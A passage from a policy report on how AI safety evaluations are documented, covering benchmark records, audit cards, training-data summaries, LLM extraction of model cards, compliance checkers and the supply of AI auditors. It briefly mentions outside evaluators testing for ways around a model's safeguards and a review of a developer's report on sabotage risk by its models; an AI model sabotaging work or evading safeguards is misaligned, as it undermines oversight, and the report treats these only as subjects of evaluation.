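The completeness figure needs more caution. The median benchmark had entries for three of the 28 fields (10.7%). But many of the fields come from a description that a language model drafts, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks on which people had tested GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The median is probably low because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no description yet. A benchmark with a thorough paper could still score 11%. Two fields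 were empty for every benchmark, including a new one that depends on volunteers to fill it in.

Outsiders can rarely check one report against another. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 7.2% of the remaining 900 or so pairs, the parties' scores differed by more than the 5% limit. That low rate is weak evidence of agreement, because most of these pairs seem to have no two scores based on the same scoring rule. Of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported directly comparable scores, 94 (52%) exceeded the limit. For example, GPT-5's results on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations.

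Chance may explain some of the disagreement. If two organizations each gave Halyard 3 a different set of 120 questions, and its true success rate was 61%, the two scores would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time.

Some of it may also come from mistakes in matching names. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind and found that the software had correctly identified 98.3% of models, 86.7% of scoring rules and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent and equally common across results, about a third of results would have at least one wrong label, although the software probably does better on well-known benchmarks. In one case, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test called MMLU-Pro, while the organization Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may not have tested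 the same model.

For safety benchmarks, the developer was the only source in 0.8% of cases, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. The low safety figure is good news about public benchmarks but weaker evidence about the private tests in system cards, such as a developer's own questions on biological weapons, which outsiders usually can't run.

### The circumstances of a test

A reader may know the temperature, the harness and the score but not how hard the testers tried. For example, an outside evaluator's report that it found no way around a model's safeguards is weak evidence if the evaluator had four days and the same access as any customer, but much stronger if it had six weeks and help from the developer's engineers.

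*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for this kind of information, based on 25 earlier papers, and used it to score 20 evaluation reports on advanced models published between October 2023 and February 2025. Some reports came from developers such as Google and OpenAI, and others from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for comprehensive coverage.

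| Subject | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, and why | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review of the work, and ways to correct it | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid them | 0.15 |

The reports covered the test itself better than the conditions under which people ran it. Only seven of the 20 specified the evaluators' access or resources, and only three covered evaluator selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Those three mostly described contracts with people who took the test as a human comparison group, not with the evaluators. The score for review overstates how often the reports covered it, because the score also counts items such as an executive summary and clear definitions. Only six reports mentioned any form of review.

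Staufer and colleagues also scored reports on three things that should appear throughout. Reports scored reasonably well on limitations (1.30) and reasons for the choice of method (1.10), but poorly on assumptions (0.56). No report explained what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

The same company could be much more informative in one document than in another. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores of 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44 across all the subjects. Fixed fields might reduce this variation, because each author would at least start from the same list.

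The scores measure how much a report covers, not how good the evaluation was. A report could earn full marks for review if its writers said that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that such disclosures are hard to verify, and warn that reporting would take up time that evaluators are already short of.

Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two called for evaluators to report their access and resources, and only eight called for them to report on the integrity of the evaluation process. One of the two was the EU's regime, which the researchers judged partly from a draft of the Code of Practice.

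The Halyard 3 record would do fairly well on the first two rows of the table and badly on the last two. It lists the developer's own staff as the evaluator, but not how long they had or whether anyone's bonus depended on an on-time release. Adding fields for time and financial interests would help a reader who already doubts the result, and would not require agreement on how to measure biological risk.

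STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations like the one in the Halyard example. Comparing existing formats, Ghosh and colleagues class STREAM as a partial reporting framework and list no schema for storing its results. A developer that follows STREAM would therefore probably still need something like Every Eval Ever before software could compare its scores with another company's.

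### Templates and free choice

Many developers don't document their models when they can choose whether and how to do so. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite a 2024 analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face. It found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, and that the cards differed widely from the established guidelines in structure and content.

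Blankvoort and colleagues studied the public summaries of training data that the EU requires, for which the law prescribes a template. They searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The duty to publish them already applied to new models, but the AI Office wasn't due to start enforcing it until August 2026, so more companies may have published summaries since.

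They also found a document on Microsoft's Phi-4 model that looked much like the template but didn't claim to be the legal summary. They scored all five documents on up to 242 points. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" covers whether readers can access and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Labelled as the legal summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
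|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | yes | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | yes | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | yes | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | yes | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | no | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Factors other than the template could explain the difference. Three of the providers that published a summary were small organizations that emphasize openness about data, and they might have written good summaries without a template. Microsoft may never have intended its document to meet the legal requirement. Documents also earn points for following the template, so one with different headings could lose points for facts it does contain. One person scored each document before a colleague checked the scores, so the two judgements weren't independent.

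Some of the points Microsoft missed do reflect missing information. Its document had no section on user data. Asked whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. A reader might pass over that sentence in an essay, but it is plainly not an answer when it appears directly under the question.

Providers that tried to complete the template properly also made mistakes. Hugging Face left out a field about synthetic data and put the information in the next one. SpeakLeash referred readers to research papers for details of its public data sources instead of giving them in the summary. The official template is a word-processing file, so nothing stops a provider from deleting a field. An online form could prevent providers from leaving out fields, but someone would have to read the answers to catch missing details.

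Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's narrative questions made the summaries harder to score consistently, because providers answered in such different ways. They recommend more questions with restricted answers. They also want a central website for the summaries, because providers could publish them almost anywhere and finding them took considerable effort.

Australia's government requires most federal bodies to publish a statement about how they use AI. It specifies what the statements must cover but lets the bodies write them in prose. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for these statements in November 2025 for *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*. The policy had been in place for more than a year, but 72 of the 173 bodies had not published one.

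All 101 statements discussed compliance with regulations, in about eight passages on average. About 98% included information on updates, such as the publication date, and over 92% described some form of monitoring. But only 41% explained what the body meant by "AI". Without a definition, readers can't tell which systems a body has left out because it doesn't consider them AI. The same uncertainty affected American agencies' inventories of AI.

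The high figure for updates suggests that authors don't need a form to report a simple fact when a rule requires it. A form may help more with items that are harder to write or easier to forget.

The Australian statements have a median length of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for a sample of privacy policies from popular apps, but they are just as hard to read. Both require about 14 years of schooling, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. The government had told agencies to use plain language, but when Pan and colleagues used a language model to assess the statements, none met the guidance on simple words. A researcher checked ten of the assessments by hand and mostly agreed with them. Requirements about content seem to have worked better than this requirement about style.

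None of these studies compares the same authors with and without a template, which would be a fairer test. As the large developers publish their first EU summaries, researchers could run this test by counting how many of the template's questions each company had already answered in its last system card before the summary.

### What readers said they needed

Ghosh and colleagues list 12 interviewees, although their abstract gives 10. Five had policy roles, and three of them also ran evaluations or led a team that did at a government agency. The others mostly tested or developed AI systems at companies. The researchers found the interviewees through their own networks, and most lived in North America.

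Eleven of the 12 raised problems with reproducing results. The technical staff wanted to know which settings a tester had used and how the scoring worked. All five people in policy roles cared about who had reported a result and said that policy staff need clear conclusions because they have little time to piece together technical details.

Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including people who designed evaluations, wrote evaluation reports or studied policy, and found a similar divide. The experts said that evaluation reports mostly assume technical readers, and that policymakers read them only at a high level. Auditors currently use the reports more than policymakers do. Several interviewees also said that people judge an evaluator's quality informally, by its reputation and their impressions of its work. That may explain why so few reports describe the evaluators in detail,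 and it puts new evaluators at a disadvantage even if their work is good.

Ghosh and colleagues responded with two views of the same data. The research view lists the missing settings by name. The summary view, which is the default, replaces them with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This design is one of the better practical arguments for structured records, because a developer can enter the facts once and software can present them differently to an engineer and a legislator's assistant.

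The summary view, like a layered privacy notice, may satisfy readers without telling them enough. A policy adviser might read that two scores are hard to compare and never learn that they are 15 points apart.

Even the research view doesn't show whether a score is safe enough. Ghosh and colleagues avoid pass marks and grades because an acceptable score depends on the law and on how someone will use the model. They also worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. This caution makes sense, but it leaves policy staff without a conclusion many of them wanted. For Halyard 3, the tool could show that a setting was missing but not whether 61% was too close to the danger threshold.

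Interviewees liked the tool, and one policy specialist said "it's huge" how much time it saves. But their interviewers had built it, and saving time doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. To test whether the tool improves decisions, researchers could give policy staff the same results in the summary view, the research view or the original documents, and ask which of two models is riskier. If some of the scores came from different harnesses, researchers could also see who noticed and whether it changed their judgement.

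Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has proposed a brief "AI Model Facts" label. The firm would benefit from rules that cost those companies little, which is a good reason to examine what the label leaves out. But a short label can be good, as the privacy label modelled on food packaging showed.

The closest thing to a reader study of an AI safety document is a survey in *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024). An AI Card is a one-page summary of an AI system, its intended use and its risks, with a machine-readable version that can hold more detail. The researchers presented the idea to 23 master's students in law, data protection and AI, who then rated it. Some of the students already held notable positions in government, industry or charities.

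The 23 students' answers produced a usability score of 66.3 out of 100. They mostly thought the card would be easy to use, but tended to agree that people would need help from a technical person. Four didn't think it would be valuable for communicating with the public. The survey recorded opinions, and some questions asked the students to guess what other people would want. It didn't test whether they could find a risk on the card or judge how serious it was.

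The students' suggestions may be more useful than their ratings. They asked for a key to the abbreviations, for details of tests and known problems, and for a section on the system's limitations.

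## Software and language models as readers of safety documents

A regulator might not need a form if software could extract the same information from the developer's prose. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a 200-page system card in minutes and return a table with a row for every test. If the tables were accurate, developers could keep writing however they liked and readers would still get fixed fields. This objection to forms is stronger now than it was in 2009, when the SEC introduced XBRL, because software then could do little with a paragraph.

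### Fifty models for under three dollars

Headings in AI documentation vary so much that ordinary software can't rely on them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under 8.

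To get round this, they built a program that searches the web for public documents about a model, one topic at a time. Three language models read the results, and each labels the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label determines the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

The models' documentation scored poorly on several safety topics. Deception, hallucinations and child safety were each worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The documentation lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety.

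At that price a regulator could afford to score every model every week, but it would have little evidence that the scores were right. Mamirov and colleagues call the program validated because it worked on many kinds of model, but they report no comparison with human raters. Their text mentions 23 topics but their table of weights lists 36, so it isn't clear how many questions the software used to score each model. An "absent" label may also mean only that the search missed the right page.

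Majority voting helps if the three language models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 3% of the time. But if one model misreads a vague paragraph about jailbreaks, the other two may well misread it the same way, and voting won't correct the mistake.

Microsoft is among the companies that the program scored at about 80%. Blankvoort and colleagues, who scored by hand, gave its document on Phi-4 only 33% for transparency. The scores are compatible because Blankvoort and colleagues judged one document against a template about training data, while the program searched all public material and gave safety the most weight.

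Even with their program, Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers publish a core of 20 to 30 fields in machine-readable form alongside the usual PDF or web page.

### What a language model drops and adds

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer give much better evidence on accuracy in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). They had a language model move the contents of 48 model cards into a standard template. The cards were for popular models on Hugging Face, and each had at least 1,000 words of description. They told the language model to add nothing, write "Not available" in empty sections and put leftover content at the end.

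To check the results, the researchers broke each original card into single facts, typically about 69 per card. A language model drafted these lists and two of the researchers corrected them. One researcher then compared each reorganised card with its list.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Facts kept in full, median card | 93.8% |
| Facts kept in full, worst card | 47.9% |
| Subsections with misplaced content | 28 of 1,440 |
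| Subsections with invented or misread content | 147 of 1,440 |
| Similarity between three runs, where 1 is identical | 0.97 |

These are good results for such an inexpensive method, and newer language models may do better than the experimental one used here, which dates from early 2025. However, results varied widely around the average. Six cards kept every fact, while one lost more than half, and a reader who sees only the reorganised version cannot tell whether facts are missing.

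The similarity figure offers limited reassurance. It compares the general meaning of two texts, so it might barely change if one run reported that safeguards were on and another that they were off. Some sections scored close to 1 because they were nearly always empty. A language model could also make the same mistake in all three runs and still score highly.

Omissions were a bigger problem in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where ten language models wrote model cards from research papers. The best model scored 4.5 out of 5 for sticking to its source but left out 21% of the fields it should have filled. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.3 but filled only 22% of the fields.

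Zhang and colleagues also gave the best model the code repository and web page that went with each paper, but it hardly improved. They concluded that the model had trouble finding facts scattered through a long text. System cards also scatter facts through a long text, so the result is worrying for anyone hoping to extract a complete safety record from one. One weakness of the benchmark is that language models also wrote the reference cards, and the best model had helped select the evidence for them.

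### The same questions in different formats

If language models read prose as well as they read tagged data, the format of a company's accounts should no longer affect how well they read them. A study led by Ariel Markelevich of Suffolk University tested this by giving a language model the accounts from 5,000 American annual reports from 2014 to 2023, as plain text, HTML or XBRL, and asking it for 26 standard accounting figures.

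Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* gives the overall error rates, and XBRL US (2025) gives the share due to scaling errors. The last column subtracts the scaling share from the overall rate, which is valid only if both are shares of all answers.

| Format | All errors | Errors of scale | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 8.16% | about 10.1% |
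| HTML | 15.75% | 5.81% | about 9.9% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 0.11% | about 9.1% |

On these figures, XBRL halves the error rate compared with plain text, but nearly all of the improvement comes from getting the scale right. For a safety form, this suggests that simple fields such as the unit, the number of questions and whether a higher score is better could prevent many mistakes. It also suggests that tags won't make a language model reliable, since the model still got about one figure in 11 wrong.

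According to XBRL International's *With AI, structured data wins the day* (2025), the advantage of structured data was greatest for figures in footnotes and other complicated places. Both XBRL bodies promote the format, so they had good reason to publicize the study.

The study didn't include PDF files, the format developers use for most system cards. In July 2026 Tesseract Academy paid for a small pilot that did. It gave the same language model 21 tasks on the annual reports of three British companies, in each of three formats (XBRL facts, HTML text and PDF text). XBRL won overall, but "not by a landslide". Its accuracy was 88.9% on questions that required extracting a figure. Supplying all the tagged facts increased token use to 2.9 times as much. Each format had only 63 questions, so a modest difference could easily be due to chance.

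Complicated PDFs can be much harder for language models to read. In *On the Comprehensibility of Multi-structured Financial Documents using LLMs and Pre-processing Tools* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly when given complicated financial PDFs directly. GPT-4o is now old, and the study didn't test the same questions with XBRL data. XBRL US's *XBRL MCP* (2026) outlines a broader comparison, which would test one language model with XBRL, the raw text of filings, and each of two commercial databases. It would also measure whether repeated runs give the same answer.

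Software that finds a figure in a document must also match it to the right standard definition. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* reports research in which the best language models, choosing from thousands of American accounting concepts, matched the facts they had extracted to the right concept only 17% of the time. A safety form with 30 fields should be far easier, provided the definitions are clear enough for a person to apply.

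Tagged data also has errors and gaps. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) points out that language models can pick up information in the narrative that the tags don't cover. An auditor therefore has reason to use both the tags and the narrative, and to look into any disagreement between them.

### Missed, invented and unqualified answers

An error rate combines mistakes that have very different consequences for a regulator. Suppose software uses the paragraph in the developer's system card to fill in the record for the invented Halyard 3.

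The software might leave "Evaluator" blank, although the paragraph starts with "We tested". An official who sees the blank can email the developer, who will point her to the sentence. It is worse if the software misses an item that nobody was expecting, such as a failed test in an appendix. If a system card makes 200 claims and the software keeps 93.8% of them, it loses about 12 and leaves no mark in the record where they were.

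A language model filling in a safety record might wrongly enter "on" beside "Safeguards". An invented answer is more dangerous than a blank because the official reading it won't know to ask. In Toma and colleagues' study, the language model added broad claims about safety practices to the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat that weren't in the original. If a regulator received 60 safety records a year with 30 sections each, a similar error rate would mean invented or misread content in about 180 of the 1,800 sections.

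Or the software might correctly quote the developer's conclusion that Halyard 3 doesn't cross its threshold, but drop the earlier sentence that written questions do not measure hands-on skill. The official would then get the wrong idea from a record in which every word is genuine. Toma and colleagues found that explanations were among the things most often missing, such as a sentence describing what an evaluation was trying to identify. The language model also kept words such as "below" and "these" after moving the text they referred to.

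A regulator could require the software to attach a quotation and page number to every entry, and have a simple program confirm that the quotation appears in the document. This would catch many made-up entries. It wouldn't catch a missing entry, because there would be no quotation to check, or a quotation that leaves out a nearby qualification. To catch those mistakes, somebody has to read the surrounding page, at least for the results that matter most.

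### Facts that nobody reported

The Halyard paragraph doesn't give the developer's margin of error, but software could calculate one from the score of 61% and the 120 questions. Software couldn't work out from the paragraph that the threshold is 65% or that the developer set it before the test. Even a better language model can only find what is in the text and work out what follows from it, so the developer has to provide the rest.

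Many facts are missing in this way. When Toma and colleagues reorganised their 48 cards, 45 had an empty section on decision thresholds, the cut-offs that turn a model's output into a yes or a no. They then had a newer language model write new cards from each model's research papers and technical files. The number of empty threshold sections fell to 33, so some of the missing facts were public but in other documents.

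The 33 remaining blanks are hard to interpret because each could mean that the model has no such cut-off, that the developer has not published it, or that the software overlooked it and entered "Not available".

Extraction can still make omissions easier to notice, though it doesn't require companies to explain them. For example, a table that an outsider compiles from 50 system cards will show which companies have no entry for deception, even if none of them agreed to fill in a form.

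### Software that judges compliance

Some tools go beyond extraction and tell a company whether it complies with the law. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse documents or test results. The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

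Tao and colleagues found no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before giving a verdict. The bank regulators' software was stricter, since it made banks explain odd figures, such as a mistyped loan total. One questionnaire treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited without asking whether the police or a private company would use it. A company with a permitted system therefore had to falsely tick "none of the practices mentioned" to continue.

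A chatbot doesn't limit users to fixed answer options, but its verdicts are less consistent. Given the same description, one chatbot called the system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot dropped a mistaken "prohibited" verdict when the user objected. The user was right, but a developer could argue just as hard against a correct verdict. A regulator using such a tool would need to record at least the version and the full conversation.

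The tools were also better at sorting systems into legal categories than at checking evidence. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four covered record-keeping and only four covered accuracy and cybersecurity. A company can describe its product in a few clicks, but it needs test results to show that the product is secure.

In *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), the developer fills in a card with 23 sections, which took 12 volunteers an average of 28 minutes. A language model then compares the relevant sections with each article of five policies, including the EU's AI Act and California's privacy law. The comparison takes less than two minutes and costs about $3.

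For comparison with some of the software's ratings, three lawyers each rated 324 pairs of a card section and a legal article, on a scale from 0 for full compliance to 5 for a critical violation. This took each lawyer 8.7 hours on average and, at $50 an hour, cost about $435 per lawyer. The software's rating was within one point of the lawyers' median 94% of the time.

That figure overstates how well the software performed, because most of the pairs involved little or no violation. If 90 of 100 pairs deserve a 0 or a 1, a program that always answers 0 will be within one point on at least 90. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is more informative. It was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking, which indicates that the software could help decide what a lawyer reads first. But the software tended to rate severe violations too low. Yang and colleagues attribute this to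 caution, which is an odd description from a regulator's point of view, because severe violations are the ones a regulator most needs to find.

PASTA also treats the developer's card as true. A developer that describes a safeguard it never built will get a favourable rating, and the software has no test logs to check the description against.

### Writing for the machine

Authors adapt when they know that software will read their work. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang found that companies whose filings attracted more automated downloads made those filings easier for software to process. That change is harmless, but the companies also changed their wording. In 2011 two finance researchers published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, which software could use to score a report's tone. Companies with many machine readers then cut back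 on those words, relative to negative words on an older, general list.

Companies are now getting similar advice about language models. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026), written for staff who deal with a company's investors, cites a study in which HTML reports influenced language models more than PDFs did. A developer that published its system card in HTML for this reason would also help readers.

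A developer can use the same language models as a regulator or a ratings website, so it could test a draft and reword a weak passage on jailbreaks until the software labelled it "detailed". Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that companies may write to raise their scores, although they expect comparisons with other companies and earlier documents to expose this. Tao and colleagues warn that users of compliance checkers can leave out facts or choose ambiguous descriptions to get a better result.

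Fixed fields leave less room for this kind of rewording. If the threshold field requires a number, the developer has to report the real figure, leave the field visibly blank or state a false figure.

### Who answers for a mistake

At six cents a model, outsiders can extract a record repeatedly for less than a developer would spend on one meeting about a form, so cost no longer determines who should fill in the fields. The stronger argument for making the developer do it is that the developer knows the answers and can take responsibility for them.

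Toma and colleagues found a small discrepancy in the files for the language model BLOOM. Its research paper gives a vocabulary size of 250,680, and its configuration file gives 250,880. Software that reads both has to pick one or report the conflict, while the developer can find out which is right. The same problem could arise if a system card and a later risk report gave different scores for the same safety test.

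If a hospital relies on a website's extracted record, which wrongly states that Halyard 3 had its safeguards on during a test, the developer can truthfully reply that it didn't claim this in its system card, and the website probably has a disclaimer. Many of the compliance checkers recommend professional advice, and Tao and colleagues note that liability stays with the user. If the developer had filled in the field itself, a regulator could at least ask it to justify the answer and, if the law allowed, punish a false one.

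However, developers make mistakes in forms too. Xiao and colleagues found mismatched labels on two-thirds of the apps in their sample. Extraction may also be the only way to get a structured record from old documents, or from companies with no legal duty to fill in a form. It also lets outsiders choose the fields, including ones that a developer would rather leave out.

A regulator could combine structured and narrative disclosure by having software draft the structured record from the system card and requiring the developer to correct and sign it. This would save work, since Toma and colleagues had to restore only about 3% of the text in a typical reorganised card, and remove or correct even less invented content. But a developer has little reason to delete an invented sentence that makes its safety practices sound better. An engineer approving a finished draft may also be less likely to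 notice a missing margin of error than one filling in an empty box.

It would therefore be safer for the developer to fill in the most important fields, such as the threshold and the state of the safeguards, and for software to draft the routine ones. The regulator could then run its own extraction on the system card and compare the result with the signed record. If they differ, either the software has misread the card or the developer has given conflicting accounts of the same test, and an official would need to read the card to find out which.

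## The supply of qualified AI auditors and its effect on uptake

When a developer's signed record and its system card disagree, someone who understands both the test and the company has to find out why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of audit providers among the most urgent obstacles to independent checks on the most advanced models.

A shortage of auditors could encourage developers to use structured formats, because it makes each hour of an auditor's time more valuable. It could also discourage them, because a format with very few readers may not seem worth the effort.

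### Counting the auditors

The number of qualified auditors depends on what counts as an audit. Brundage and colleagues mean a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to information that isn't public. They thought that auditing in this sense did not yet exist in December 2025. The closest examples included the evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place that review on the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and no one had reached a higher level.

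Counting the outside evaluators named in system cards is an unreliable way to estimate the number of qualified auditors. Anthropic's system cards mention Eleos AI Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but developers sometimes use outside evaluators without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the count would miss some. It would also include organizations that have never done anything like an audit, because most evaluators get only the access that any customer has.

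Official lists of AI assessors mostly cover skills other than judging tests for dangerous capabilities. The bodies that European governments designate under the AI Act check certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric tools. Accredited certifiers check whether a company has a proper system for managing its AI. An organization could do either job well and still be unable to judge a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

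The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) states that many AI auditing firms already exist, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, largely because of New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software. Under that law, these firms mainly compare how often a tool selects people from different groups.

In September 2026, California enacted a law requiring a state agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with Californian AI law without registering. There will be no registered auditors until the register opens.

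Even then, the register will be a poor measure of capacity, because one entry could be a single consultant or a corporation with thousands of staff. Auditors must submit their certifications, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedures, but the law doesn't require them to pass an exam. It requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, and the agency can add standards of competence. A companion law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). A June draft defined these as auditors with demonstrated expertise in judging whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum. A list of such organizations could be more informative than the general register, though it still wouldn't show how many audits they could take on.

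Brundage and colleagues want someone to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing, so they presumably knew of no good existing measure.

Research on AI auditing doesn't suggest a settled profession either. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how an AI system interacts with other components and its surroundings. They kept 58, and nearly two-thirds of these proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one, which makes it hard to train auditors in a standard method. Only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The search was run in November 2024, so it missed a great deal of recent work on frontier models.

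### Expertise, accreditation and liability

An auditor of a frontier developer needs to know about AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and some of the work needs a specialist in a field such as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect that few organizations will have all of this expertise. They suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report. For example, a large professional services firm could supply the staff and procedures while a small AI evaluator ran the tests.

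They also want to recruit academics, from graduate students to professors, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. This could quickly enlarge the pool of auditors. But a doctoral student who hopes to work for a developer in two years may be reluctant to embarrass it now, so the extra auditors might not all be independent.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors. The basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could earn additional certificates in specialist subjects. People without accreditation could still gain experience by doing limited work on audits. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for the auditors of American listed companies.

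If a regulator sets strict entry requirements for auditors before many people can meet them, it reduces the supply just as demand begins. Requiring more audits than qualified people can carry out encourages them to cut corners, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

Fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply further. An audit firm usually has far less money than the developer it audits, and a bad report could lower the developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors may therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion would be most useful. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave both auditor and developer free of liability for the same harm.

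A structured record could make an auditor feel safer from blame or more exposed to it. If the record marks which entries she checked, she can show that a false entry elsewhere was outside her work. But if she approved an entry that said "safeguards off" when the safeguards were on, her mistake is much easier to prove than one in a careless sentence in a long report.

Because there are so few developers, auditors may also come to depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when they do. If three firms shared ten frontier developers equally, each would have three or four such clients, and losing one would cost it a quarter to a third of its revenue from frontier audits. More auditors would give developers more choice, but each auditor would have fewer frontier clients and might depend on them even more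 unless it also had other work.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit from a larger audit market. This is more reason for caution about their case for audits than about their claim that few people are ready to do them.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two, Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

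Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes the signed act. The audit duty applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

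Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the Senate's text from May, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements for a safety framework and for public reports. The developer must publish and follow the framework, which has to explain, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, protects its model from theft and responds to serious incidents.

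Checking whether a developer followed its own framework is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe. Suppose the developer of Halyard 3 has a framework that requires a biology test with a threshold set in advance. An auditor could confirm that the developer chose 65% before the test, that the model scored 61%, and that the developer then took the steps its framework prescribes for that result. The auditor wouldn't necessarily have to decide whether 65% was a sensible threshold.

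Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer must give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer may make her read the material on its premises and forbid her to copy it or take notes, so she probably couldn't run her own software on the documents to extract the test results. A structured record on the developer's own system would save her more time than it would save an outsider who can download a public system card.

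Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

The table compares what Illinois requires the report to contain with California's requirements for registered auditors and with the standard report that Brundage and colleagues propose.

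| Item | Illinois | California | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor covered | method and information reviewed | scope and objectives | scope, exclusions and reasons for them |
| Main finding | whether the developer substantially complied | results and the basis for them | overall conclusion, with any reservations |
| Gaps in access or evidence | no separate item | yes | yes |
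| Confidence in the findings | no separate item | no separate item | a level on a four-step scale |
| Conflicts of interest | yes | in separate rules | in separate rules |

All three mostly prescribe headings, which an auditor can fill with prose. The proposed confidence level is the only item in the table with a fixed scale. Illinois's report could be hard to interpret without a confidence level, because an auditor who interviewed 50 employees and one who read only what the company gave her might both conclude that a developer does "substantially comply." Readers should be able to find the difference in the method section, but they would have to look for it.

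The act also requires structured disclosure. When large developers release a model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The May text doesn't define "machine-readable" or name a schema, and it lets developers put the information in a system card. One developer might publish a file with a field for every threshold, while another might post a web page of ordinary paragraphs and argue that software can read it. The audit covers this requirement too, so auditors may be the first to decide which of these is good enough.

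### Whether enough auditors will exist by 2028

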